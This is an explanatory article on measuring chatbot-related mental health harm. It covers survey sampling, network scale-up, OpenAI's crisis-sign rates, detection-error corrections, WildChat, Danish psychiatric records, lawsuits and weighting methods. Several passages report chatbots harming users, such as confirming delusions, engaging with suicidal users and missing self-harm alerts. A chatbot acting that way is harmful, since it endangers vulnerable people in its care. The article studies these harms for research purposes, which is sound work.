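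How many people have a degree of zero, meaning they know no one else in the target population, depends on how that population is defined. If it includes everyone who uses a chatbot, few people will have a degree of zero, since about half of American adults use one. Someone with almost no friends or relatives could still be out of reach. But a study of all users would find few cases of serious harm, and researchers can already reach most users through probability panels. Respondent-driven sampling is more useful for studying people who use a chatbot as a partner or a therapist, but a much larger share of them may know no other such user.

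Secrecy has the same effect as isolation. Two close friends may each talk to an AI companion every night without telling the other. Both would report knowing no other users (a degree of zero), and neither would think to offer the other a recruitment coupon.

Respondent-driven sampling cannot show how many AI companion users know no other users, because everyone it reaches knows at least one. Researchers could get a rough figure by asking members of a probability panel whether they use an AI companion and, if so, how many other users they know. If 5% say none, leaving them out can't change the estimate by more than five percentage points. If 50% say none, respondent-driven sampling is probably the wrong method. The figure would be too low if isolated people are less likely to answer the panel's surveys.

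### Asking people about others they know

Another method relies on personal networks without recruiting through them. In network scale-up, researchers ask a sample of the general population how many people they know and how many of those belong to the hidden group. Xu, Jing and colleagues (2022), in *Summarizing methods for estimating population size for key populations*, review its use in HIV research. In its simplest form:

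estimated prevalence = members of the group whom respondents know / all the people whom respondents know

Suppose 1,000 respondents each know 300 people, for a total of 300,000 acquaintances. If chatbots have harmed 0.4% of the population, the respondents should know about 1,200 harmed people, counting each person once for every respondent who knows them. The estimate would be 1,200 / 300,000, or 0.4%.

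Network scale-up does not require harmed users to answer a survey, admit anything to a researcher or know another user. Someone who has never met another AI companion user can still be counted through the answers of a sister or colleague, so the method avoids the degree-zero problem for people who have ordinary relationships.

But the method works only if members of the hidden group have as many acquaintances as everyone else and those acquaintances know they belong to it. Xu and colleagues call a failure of the second condition transmission error. Both conditions are doubtful for chatbot harm, and a harmed user with no acquaintances would never be counted. If harmed users have half as many acquaintances as other people, respondents in the example will know only 600 of them. If half of those acquaintances are also unaware of the harm, respondents will report 300, and the estimate will be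 0.1%, a quarter of the true rate.

Researchers could correct the estimate if they knew how many acquaintances harmed users have and how many of those know about the harm. They would have to ask harmed users, and those who agreed to talk would probably be more open than the rest, so the correction would be too small.

Respondents can also report harm that did not happen, for instance by blaming a chatbot for a friend's breakdown that had another cause. In the example, a mistake about one acquaintance in 1,000 would add about 300 false cases to the 300 true ones and hide part of the undercount.

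Network scale-up would have missed Sophie Rottenberg, because her parents and best friend did not know about her conversations with ChatGPT while she was alive. If asked in January 2025 whether they knew anyone who talked to a chatbot about suicide, they could not have named her. They could have done so only after finding the conversations, and only if the question included people who had died.

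## Counting harm from chat logs, health records and public reports

Sophie Rottenberg hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, but her ChatGPT account contained a record of them. Companies, hospitals, newspapers and courts all hold records of people who never agreed to join a study. However, each kind of record leaves out some users, and researchers can usually count only signs of distress, clinicians' remarks or accusations, which are not the same as harm caused by a chatbot.

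### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the largest count of this kind. It estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of three types of trouble in a given week.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
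| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users belong to more than one group, so adding up the three user figures would count them more than once.

Because nobody had to volunteer, this count covers everyone who used ChatGPT that week, including a 24-year-old in a manic episode who would never open a survey. It leaves out people who use only other chatbots, people who have quit and people who have died. It also misses problems that users don't write about. For example, a man who gradually stops seeing his friends because he prefers talking to ChatGPT may never type anything that looks like a crisis.

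OpenAI's percentages estimate how many users are in a dangerous situation, not how often ChatGPT replies badly or how often a bad reply causes harm. A user who shows signs of suicidal planning may have made the plan before opening ChatGPT, and the conversation may have helped, made things worse or changed nothing. The signs alone are therefore not evidence that ChatGPT did harm.

ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* gives OpenAI's 0.15% estimate alongside the 800 million weekly users OpenAI announced in the same month. Together they imply about 1.2 million people, which is a fair reading of the estimate as it stood in October 2025. But the report adds that ChatGPT fails to direct people to helplines 9% of the time, which readers could easily mistake for the rate of bad replies. That figure seems to come from a test in which the model behaved as OpenAI wanted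 in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Multiplying 0.15% by 9% would therefore not give the share of users who received a bad reply.

A weekly rate is also a poor guide to how many people are affected in a year. Suppose the same people use ChatGPT every week. The yearly figure is 0.15% if the same 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning each week, and 7.8% (52 × 0.15%) if a different 0.15% do. The true figure must be between the two, and OpenAI could narrow the range by publishing monthly and yearly figures from the same logs.

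OpenAI does not appear to have updated these rates as of December 2026. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which it published in February, contains no new ones. The company's user base has since grown to 1.2 billion, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, published in October. Multiplying the 2025 rates by that number would be a mistake because OpenAI has replaced the models it was measuring, newer users may differ from earlier ones, and the company warned at the time that its estimates could change materially as its definitions and methods developed.

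Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports October 2026 figures on how long teenagers use ChatGPT. Teenagers average under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. The average can be low even if some teenagers use ChatGPT very heavily. If 2% of teenagers spent three hours a day on it and the rest spent ten minutes, the average would be 13.4 minutes. The figures probably also leave out teenagers whose accounts OpenAI mistakes for adults' accounts.

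OpenAI also found that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes, according to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Without a comparison group that saw no reminder, nobody can tell how many would have stopped anyway.

### How detection errors distort a rare rate

A company can't read the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, so it has to rely on software to flag the worrying ones. The software misses some genuine cases and wrongly flags some other users. Its sensitivity is the share of genuine cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of all other users that it correctly does not flag.

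Suppose 0.15% of 1,000,000 users, or 1,500 people, are planning suicide. With a sensitivity of 80%, the software flags 1,200 of them and misses 300. With a specificity of 99.9%, it wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 998,500 users, or about 1,000 people. The company would report that about 2,200 users, or 0.22%, showed signs of planning suicide, but about 45% of them would be false alarms. Even a tiny error rate among ordinary users has a large effect, as it did with careless survey answers.

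A company that knows both error rates can work backwards to the true rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this gives (0.0022 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0012 / 0.799, which is 0.15%.

OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, as doctors do when they screen for a rare disease. The post doesn't give its software's sensitivity or specificity, or make clear whether the published rates are already corrected for errors. If 0.15% is the uncorrected share of users that the software flagged, the true rate could be well above or below it.

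| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate, if software flags 0.15% | False alarms among flagged users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.99% | 0.28% | 7% |
| 80% | 99.99% | 0.18% | 7% |
| 80% | 99.95% | 0.13% | 33% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.10% | 67% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 0.06% | 67% |

The estimate is sensitive to specificity. If specificity were 99.85%, false alarms alone would account for every flag, and the formula would give a true rate of zero. Any lower value gives a negative rate, which means the assumed specificity must be wrong.

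Reviewers can fairly easily estimate what share of the flags is genuine by reading the conversations of 500 randomly chosen flagged users. Missed cases are much harder to find. In the example, 300 of them are spread among about 998,000 unflagged users, so reviewers who checked 10,000 unflagged users would find only about three. They could find more by concentrating on conversations that the software scored just below its threshold, as long as they corrected their estimate for the uneven sampling.

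Error rates can also differ between groups of users. Suppose the software wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and one flag is enough to count a user. Someone who sends ten messages a week has a 0.01% chance of being wrongly counted that week, while someone who sends 1,000 has a chance of about 1%. Heavy users would then appear more distressed than light users even if both groups were equally distressed. A company would have to compare users who had written similar amounts, or measure the false-alarm rate separately for heavy users.

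Software may also miss people at the beginning of a crisis. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and ChatGPT sent the parents no alerts. OpenAI replied that linking can take hours to take effect and that most of the tests may have finished before then. According to 凤凰网, the testers answered that some accounts had been linked long enough, and that alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The 2025 estimates rely on a different system, whose sensitivity this test did not measure. But if software needs weeks of conversation to recognize a crisis, it will undercount short ones.

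According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, trained staff review conversations flagged for possible self-harm before ChatGPT notifies a person the user has chosen. If OpenAI published the share of flags that reviewers confirmed, outsiders could estimate the system's false-alarm rate. The number of confirmed cases would be less useful because it depends on how much the reviewers can read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

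### Public collections of chats

Researchers outside the companies often use WildChat, a public collection of millions of real conversations with OpenAI's models. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organization, built it by offering free access to the models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI software. In return, users agreed to share their conversations. WildChat is therefore a sample of volunteers who came across the site and were willing to let strangers read what they typed. Someone who tells a chatbot what they would tell nobody else might well refuse, though free access might attract some distressed people who can't afford a subscription.

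Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with Microsoft's logs from Bing Copilot, a chatbot connected to a search engine. They drew a random sample of about 175,000 Copilot conversations from April to September 2024, and separately followed about 12,000 users. Nobody in the Copilot data had volunteered. WildChat and Copilot users turned to their chatbots for very different things, as the shares of conversations at the end of the study period show.

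| Purpose of the conversation | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a simple fact | 49.2% | 16.6% |
| Gathering information on a complex question | 19.2% | 11.3% |
| Generating text | 11.6% | 55.3% |

WildChat's mix of purposes and topics most resembled that of Copilot's most active users. Many of WildChat's later conversations came from large batches of nearly identical prompts for jobs such as translation. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore excluded all conversations after August 2024, and they conclude that WildChat "does not represent typical user–AI interactions".

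Copilot is an imperfect baseline because people look up more facts in a chatbot attached to a search engine. The comparison also didn't cover distress, so it can't show whether WildChat overrepresents or underrepresents vulnerable users. It does show that a harm rate measured in WildChat could differ greatly from the rate among ordinary users, and that collecting more conversations the same way would not correct this.

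WildChat is also poorly suited to counting people because it identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address, which can change from day to day or be shared by a whole household. After cleaning the data, Hicke and Tomlinson had about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 per address. With so few conversations per address, researchers would struggle to follow a delusion over several weeks.

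Cleaning the data could remove some of the people a harm study should count. To exclude shared networks, Hicke and Tomlinson dropped every address that had more than 161 conversations or was linked to more than three countries, states or languages. These rules removed only 3,099 addresses but about a fifth of all conversations. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the conversation limit would also exclude someone who opens several new chats every night for months.

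Alarming text in a conversation may not describe the person who typed it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 English conversations from WildChat's first release and found that over a third involved fiction, including roleplay and erotica. A small number of very active users produced much of it. One revised the same time-travel story in more than 30 conversations. If the heroine of such a story were suicidal, software that counted conversations could report one healthy author as 30 cases. Fiction may be less common among ordinary ChatGPT users, but the same problem arises whenever software flags suicidal language in chat logs.

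Other researchers collect logs from people who say a chatbot harmed them. The logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* came through an online survey and the Human Line Project, a support organization for people emotionally harmed by AI. One log ends with the user's suicide, so someone else presumably submitted it. Such a collection can include people who have died, unlike a survey of users, but only if someone finds the conversations and knows where to send them. Survey participants who donate their chat histories must volunteer twice, first to take the survey and then to share their chats.

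### Psychiatric records in Denmark

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched for harm in psychiatric staff's notes about their patients. Their paper, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients with mental illness*, covers more than ten million notes on all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. The patients did not have to agree to take part, so nobody could refuse, ignore an invitation or drop out.

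The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT suggested, such as "ChatGBT". They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read each note independently, then discussed their disagreements. They judged that chatbot use had possibly harmful consequences for 38 patients. The most common problem was delusions, in 11 patients. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders, for example when patients used a chatbot to count calories.

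The 38 cases are 0.07% of the patients, the same percentage OpenAI gives for weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The match is a coincidence. OpenAI counted signs of illness among all its users in one week, while the Danish figure is for suspected harm among psychiatric patients over nearly three years.

The Vanderbilt records offer a more informative comparison. Bergson and colleagues found worsening psychosis linked to chatbots in 0.013% of patients there. The Danish rate is over five times as high, but it includes every kind of harm. The Danish rate for delusions alone, based on 11 patients, is 0.020%. The two hospital systems' figures for psychosis are therefore fairly similar, though both depend on what staff happened to write down.

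Staff probably recorded very little of the patients' chatbot use. Only 0.23% of the Danish patients had any note that mentioned a chatbot, while *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health. Those surveys covered the general population or people who already used chatbots, and chatbot use was less common early in the Danish study. But even if 5% of the patients had used a chatbot this way, that would be about 2,700 people, more than 20 times the number whose notes mention one.

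Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. The search probably missed many cases, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, patients may not have brought them up, and a note that mentioned only Character.AI or "an AI" would not have matched the search terms. The number missed is unknown. If staff recorded half of all harmful cases, the true number would be 76, or 0.14% of patients. If they recorded one in 20, it would be 760, or 1.4%.

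Some of the 38 patients might also have become just as ill without a chatbot. The researchers had no way to find out, and they say their study does not establish cause. The count could therefore overstate how many patients a chatbot made worse, even if it understates how many had an illness that involved a chatbot.

Psychiatrists' notes can't show whether harmful use is more common than helpful use. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that 32 patients used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 used them for practical tasks. But a psychiatrist is far more likely to record that ChatGPT confirmed a patient's delusion than that it helped the patient plan meals.

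Trends are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Notes mentioning chatbots became more frequent over the period, and Østergaard attributes part of the rise to staff becoming more aware of the technology. Extensive news coverage of "AI psychosis" could increase the number of recorded cases even if the number of patients harmed stayed the same.

The psychiatric records omit people who never reach psychiatric care, including those who talk to a chatbot instead of seeing a doctor and those who die before anyone notices they are ill. Roughly 4% of the region's population of about 1.4 million are psychiatric patients there. But the records can include people in a first psychotic episode as soon as they reach a hospital.

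A hospital could improve the data considerably by having staff ask every new patient the same few questions about chatbot use. Researchers would then know how many patients used chatbots without any problem, and could compare them with those who came to harm. The figures would no longer depend on which clinicians chose to ask, though they would still cover only patients, and some patients would hide their use.

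### News reports and lawsuits

Surveys of users can't reach people who have died, but their families can make the deaths public. In August 2025, for example, a California family sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine. News reports and lawsuits therefore include some of the worst outcomes. But like other collections of harm reports, they don't show how many people used the AI systems, so they can't give a rate of harm. Nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported, or how many of the deaths would have happened anyway.

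Chung and colleagues found 36 cases in English and French news reports from around the world. The Danish researchers found 38 in a single region of 1.4 million people. The two collections contain different kinds of harm, since the press concentrates on deaths and the Danish cases were mostly patients in treatment. Still, the similar totals show that a count of news stories is a poor measure of how many people are affected.

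Journalists' choices about what to cover also affect who appears to be harmed. Among the reports that gave the necessary details, 90% of those about minors described a death (19 of 21), compared with 49% of those about adults (17 of 35). A teenager who recovers after a week in hospital is unlikely to make the news, and the family may not want coverage, so these figures don't show that harm is more often fatal in teenagers. The reports also rarely had official confirmation, with more than half relying on chat logs or screenshots and only 1 of 61 citing medical or police documents.

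Comparisons between chatbots are just as unreliable. ChatGPT featured in 51 of the 71 articles and Character.AI in 10, but these counts don't adjust for the number of users. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, while Gupta and colleagues put Character.AI's monthly users at over 20 million, so Character.AI received roughly nine times as much coverage per user. That ratio doesn't prove Character.AI is more dangerous, because a single death can produce many articles, and weekly and monthly user counts are not comparable.

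Databases of AI incidents have the same problems. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news. Its entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) covers the Danish study. If researchers counted entries, the 38 patients would count as one incident, as would a news story about one person. The entry also describes chatbot use as having "directly led" to worsening mental health, a stronger claim than the Danish researchers made.

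Harm leads to a lawsuit only if somebody finds the conversations, suspects that the chatbot was to blame, and persuades a lawyer to take the case. Families of people who lived alone or deleted their chats may never sue. The number of lawsuits can also jump without any change in the number of people harmed. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a court had combined a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. Monthly lawsuit counts would then surge because of when the lawyers filed, not when people were harmed.

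The documents in these cases may be more useful than the number of cases. Courts can order companies to hand over internal records, which might include how often their software flags users and how often it is wrong. But much of that material could stay confidential, and the plaintiffs' chat logs would still cover only people who sued.

### Crisis referrals that companies must report

As enacted in 2025, California's Senate Bill 243 requires companion chatbot operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. Reporting begins in July 2027 and covers the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. Operators must also explain how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and the office must publish the data.

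This count will not depend on users volunteering, but it will measure referrals rather than people. A company that reports 50,000 referrals may have sent one each to 50,000 users or ten each to 5,000. The total will also depend on how readily the chatbot suggests a helpline. If a company lowers that threshold, referrals could double even though its users are no more suicidal than before. A regulator who treated a high number as a bad result would reward companies for detecting fewer users at risk.

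A referral also doesn't show what happened to the user. Users can decline it and keep talking, a situation that *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) addresses. Researchers won't be able to match the reports to health records, because the law bars the reports from including users' personal information.

The referral counts would be much more useful if each company also published three figures: how many different users received a referral, how many people used the chatbot that year, and how often the software was wrong in a random sample of conversations checked by clinicians. Researchers could then calculate a rate and correct it with the Rogan–Gladen formula. The corrected rate would estimate only the share of users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts. To learn whether the chatbot had made those thoughts more or less likely, researchers would need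 a comparison, for example by randomly varying a safety feature between users and following both groups.

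## Correcting estimates with weights and selection models

Most researchers who study chatbot harm have only volunteers' survey answers, without company logs or national registers. They can try to correct their estimates afterwards with weights or a selection model. Weighting makes some respondents count for more than others so that the sample matches the target population in certain respects, which requires information from outside the survey. With a selection model, researchers try to estimate how the people who stayed away differ from those who took part, but they have to rely on assumptions that the survey data can't confirm.

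### Weighting by vulnerability

The simplest method is post-stratification. Researchers divide the population into groups, called cells, and combine the cells' average answers according to their true sizes:

estimate = sum of (cell's share of the population × average answer in the cell)

The invented survey of 1,000,000 users found a prevalence of 0.24% instead of the true 0.39%. Correcting it takes only two weighting cells, vulnerable users and everyone else. In the survey, 4% of vulnerable respondents and 0.2% of the others reported harm. If the researchers know that 5% of all users are vulnerable, their estimate becomes 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.39%.

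Inverse-probability weighting gives the same figure. Each respondent gets a weight of 1 divided by their response propensity. Vulnerable users responded at 2% and other users at 10%, so each vulnerable respondent represents 50 people and each other respondent represents 10. The 40 harmed vulnerable respondents represent 2,000 people and the 190 other harmed respondents represent 1,900, for a total of 3,900 harmed users. The degree weights in respondent-driven sampling apply the same idea to the chance of receiving a coupon.

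Post-stratification requires only the size of each cell, but inverse-probability weighting usually requires a second dataset that represents the target population and contains individual people's answers to the same questions. Researchers pool the two datasets and fit a model that predicts which one each person came from, which lets them use many characteristics at once.

Weighting can make estimates from a small survey unstable. If the researchers had invited 10,000 users, only about 10 vulnerable ones would have answered. None of them would have been harmed two times in three, and the weighted estimate would then be about 0.19%. A single harmed respondent among them would raise it to about 0.69%.

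The result also depends on the assumed share of users who are vulnerable. If the researchers wrongly assumed 3%, they would get 0.31%, and if they assumed 8%, they would get 0.50%.

### When harm itself keeps people away

Weighting worked in the example because harmed and unharmed users in the same group were equally likely to answer. Statisticians call such data missing at random, given vulnerability. The name is confusing because vulnerable users were far less likely to answer than others. The term means that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether someone is missing is unrelated to the outcome.

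Now suppose harm discourages people from answering. Unharmed vulnerable users still respond at a rate of 2%, but harmed ones respond at 1%, perhaps because some are in hospital. The survey receives answers from 960 unharmed and 20 harmed vulnerable users, so their rate of harm appears to be 2.04%. The weighted estimate is 0.05 × 2.04% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.29%. The data are missing not at random, and weighting by vulnerability removes less than half of the error.

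The researchers could not detect this bias from the answers alone. They would expect to see 20 harmed people among 980 vulnerable respondents if 4% of the group were harmed and those people answered half as often as the others, but also if 2.04% were harmed and everyone in the group was equally likely to answer. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* makes the same point about HIV surveys, where researchers cannot verify from the data which kind of missingness they have. The problem arises in those surveys because people who know or suspect that they are HIV-positive are more likely to decline a test, according to *Adjusting HIV prevalence estimates for non-participation*.

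The table shows the invented survey with three response rates among harmed vulnerable users. Everyone else's response rates stay the same as before, and the true prevalence is 0.39% in all three cases.

| Response rate of harmed vulnerable users | Unweighted estimate | Weighted by vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.22% | 0.29% |
| 2% | 0.24% | 0.39% |
| 4% | 0.28% | 0.57% |

In the last row, weighting makes the estimate worse. The unweighted survey had too few vulnerable users, but harmed users were overrepresented among them, so the two errors partly cancelled. Weighting corrected only the shortage of vulnerable users.

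*On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Si, 2020) shows that weighting reduces the bias if the error it removes and the error it leaves behind have the same sign, or if the error removed is more than twice as large as the error left behind. The last row meets neither condition, because the errors have opposite signs and the one removed (−0.29 percentage points) is only 1.6 times as large as the one left behind (+0.18).

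The earlier formula, applied within each cell, gives the remaining bias. Among vulnerable users in the first row, the covariance of response propensity and harm is −0.000384 and the mean propensity is 0.0196. Dividing the covariance by the mean propensity gives −0.0196. Multiplying that by the group's 5% share of the population gives −0.00098, or about −0.10 percentage points, which is the gap between 0.39% and 0.29%.

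### Why age, sex and education are not enough

Researchers seldom know how many users are vulnerable, so they usually weight by age, sex and education, because a census or large government survey gives totals for those. This weighting can leave almost all of the bias in place.

Suppose that 40% of the invented platform's users are under 30, and that 7.5% of them are vulnerable, compared with 3.3% of older users. With the original response rates of 2% and 10%, 39.2% of respondents will be under 30. This is so close to the platform's 40% that weighting by age barely changes the estimate, which moves from 0.2396% to 0.2399%. Adding sex and education would help only if the three characteristics together distinguished vulnerable users from the rest much better than age alone does. They may not, since demographic characteristics explained very little of the excess depression among crowdworkers.

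A known total for distress or isolation would help much more. In Momen and colleagues' Danish survey, weights that included visits to doctors closed over half of the gap in psychiatric diagnoses. Such totals are hard to find for chatbot users. A national health survey may measure depression, but it covers all adults and may itself underrepresent distressed people. A census may record who lives alone, but that is a weak measure of isolation.

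Researchers could ask a probability panel about both chatbot use and distress, then weight a larger opt-in sample to match. Chatbot companies could also publish how many accounts send more than, for example, 1,000 messages a week. If respondents could look up their own count, researchers could at least correct for having too few or too many heavy users in their sample.

Weighting by the right variable may still not correct an estimate. For example, weighting the Næstved health study by psychiatric history would barely have corrected its estimated death rate, because the psychiatric patients who took part were much healthier than those who didn't.

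### Borrowing information for small groups

Weighting by many characteristics at once produces thousands of cells, many of them with few respondents or none. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) handles this by first estimating the average outcome in each cell with a statistical model. When a cell has few respondents, the model also uses information from other cells. Researchers then average the estimates, weighting each by its cell's population, as in ordinary post-stratification. They therefore need a population count for every combination of characteristics in the model.

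In the simplest version that Si describes, the estimate for a cell is approximately:

cell estimate = (cell average + δ × sample average) / (1 + δ)

δ = variance within the cell / (respondents in the cell × variance between cells)

Suppose a distress scale has a variance of 100 within cells and 25 between them, and the sample average is 50. If a cell has four respondents with an average of 70, δ is 1 and the cell estimate is 60, halfway between the two averages. With 40 respondents, δ is 0.1 and the estimate is 68. Pulling small cells toward the sample average keeps four unusual people from swinging the result. But it also changes the estimates most for the groups least willing to answer, which is a drawback when those groups are the ones at risk.

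In practice, researchers use a model that pulls estimates for small cells towards a prediction based on the cells' characteristics instead of towards the sample average. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) stresses that MRP needs variables strongly related to the outcome, and cites earlier work that found the choice of variables more important than the choice of model. Election pollsters have such variables, including party identification, and Si mentions a study that used MRP to estimate voting in the 2012 American presidential election from a poll of 350,000 Xbox users. Nobody yet knows what predicts chatbot harm nearly as well as party identification predicts votes. MRP also assumes that data are missing at random within cells, so it would not correct the 0.29% estimate.

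### Tests against known values

In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) tested weighting on over 30,000 interviews from three opt-in panels, comparing the results with 24 benchmarks from government surveys. Before weighting, the estimates were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. The best method reduced the error to about 6 points, removing only about 30% of the bias.

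The choice of variables mattered much more than the choice of method. Mercer and colleagues first weighted by demographics, then added four variables linked to politics, such as party identification and voter registration, which cut the average error by a further 1.4 points. More elaborate methods never improved on raking, a basic method that adjusts the sample to match population totals one variable at a time, by more than 0.3 points.

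The political variables helped most where they were relevant. On questions about political engagement, the average error was 22.3 points before weighting, 19.4 after demographic weighting and 10.6 with the political variables. On questions about personal finance, the political variables made the estimates slightly worse. By analogy, weights for a study of chatbot harm should include variables such as loneliness, psychiatric history and hours of use.

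A more encouraging result comes from UK Biobank, a British health study that invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 and enrolled 5.5% of them. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) compared its participants with people of the same ages in the same areas, using records from a census with a 95% response rate. They used ten kinds of information recorded in both sources, including health, work, housing and education, to estimate each participant's chance of volunteering.

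| Characteristic | UK Biobank | After weighting | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| In poor health | 4.4% | 8.5% | 9.3% |
| Unable to work | 3.3% | 6.5% | 6.9% |
| Owns home | 89.9% | 75.3% | 73.6% |
| Lives alone | 18.5% | 18.6% | 18.1% |

People in poor health were missing in large numbers, but people who live alone were not. The weighted figures are close to the census partly because the weights were based on these characteristics.

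Associations between characteristics are a harder test of weighting. In the unweighted data, people born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger people to report poor health, the reverse of what the census shows. Across 21 associations between pairs of characteristics, weighting removed 87% of the bias on average. When van Alten and colleagues left the two characteristics being tested out of the weights, weighting still removed about 69%.

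The 69% figure is the better guide for chatbot research because no census records chatbot harm. It is probably still optimistic, because the weights included several measures closely related to the ones left out, and a chatbot researcher would rarely have a reference dataset this good. Weighting also reduced the effective sample size to about 32% of the original. That loss is less of a problem for UK Biobank, which has nearly 500,000 participants, than it would be for a survey of 1,000 chatbot users.

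### Heckman's selection model

When data are missing not at random, researchers sometimes turn to a model that the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s. It has one equation for participation and one for the outcome:

willingness to take part = a + b × characteristics + c × excluded variable + u

outcome = d + e × characteristics + v

People take part if their willingness is above zero, and researchers see the outcome only for those who do. The error term u covers unrecorded factors that affect participation, and v covers unrecorded factors that affect the outcome. If u and v are uncorrelated, the data are missing at random. If shame about a chatbot relationship makes people both more distressed and less willing to answer, u and v are negatively correlated, and respondents will be less distressed than the population.

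To estimate that correlation credibly, researchers need a variable that affects participation but has no other link to the outcome. It is called an excluded variable because it appears in the participation equation but not in the outcome equation. A randomly chosen payment is a good candidate. Suppose researchers offer $5 to half of the people they invite and $50 to the other half. With $5, 20% respond and their average distress is 46. With $50, 50% respond and the average is 48. Because the offers were random, the two halves should be equally distressed overall. If the payment doesn't change how people answer, the higher average must come from the extra people the larger payment persuaded, which suggests that reluctant people are more distressed.

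The model then extends this pattern to people who refused both offers. If u and v follow bell curves, the gap between respondents and the whole population is proportional to the inverse Mills ratio, which is 1.40 when 20% respond, 0.80 when 50% do and 0 when everyone does. Distress rose by 2 points as the ratio fell by 0.60, so it should rise by about another 2.7 points as the ratio falls from 0.80 to 0, which puts the estimated average for everyone at about 50.7. But half of the population would not respond even for $50, and the estimate for them depends on the assumed bell curves.

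HIV researchers have used the interviewer's identity as the model's excluded variable. Some interviewers are better than others at persuading people to take an HIV test, and *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* argues that an interviewer's identity is plausibly unrelated to whether a respondent has HIV. *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* uses both interviewer identity and a gift voucher to estimate HIV prevalence among women.

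| Method | Excluded variable | HIV prevalence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Tested women only | None | 27% (26–28%) |
| Imputation, assuming missing at random | None | 28% (28–29%) |
| Selection model, bell curves | Interviewer | 35% (31–39%) |
| Selection model, bell curves | Gift voucher | 33% (23–42%) |
| Selection model, another form of correlation | Interviewer | 37% (33–41%) |
| Selection model, another form of correlation | Gift voucher | 39% (31–47%) |

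Imputation, which fills in missing results from recorded characteristics such as age, education and household assets, raised the estimate by only one point. The selection models raised it by 6 to 12 points, which fits the evidence that people who suspect they have HIV avoid the test. However, changing only the assumed form of the correlation moved the voucher estimate from 33% to 39%. The true prevalence is unknown, so nobody can say which model came closest.

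The excluded variable must also change how many people take part. The two invitations in Sturgis and colleagues' gambling experiment would not have worked as an excluded variable, because both produced a response rate of 41%. They attracted different people, but with equal response rates, a Heckman model with one equation for willingness would estimate that the invitation had no effect on participation.

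### Who donated their Character.AI chats

In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied Heckman's model to users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. They recruited American adults on Prolific who had used the service for over a month and talked to at least three characters. The 1,131 people who completed the survey each earned $4. They could earn another $20 by installing a browser extension and donating their chat histories, and 237 (21%) did.

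Because everyone had answered the survey, Zhang and colleagues could compare donors with non-donors. After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds of donating were about 17% lower for each additional point of well-being and about 43% lower for each additional unit on a scale of how intensely people used the chatbots. Single people and people who felt comfortable telling chatbots private things were more likely to donate. (The paper's text describes donors as more intense users, but its regression table shows the opposite.)

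The donated chats therefore over-represent unhappy users, which would tend to exaggerate how common distress is, and under-represent intense users, which could hide problems that come with heavy use. Donors also chose which conversations to share, and a model of who donates can't correct for the conversations they held back.

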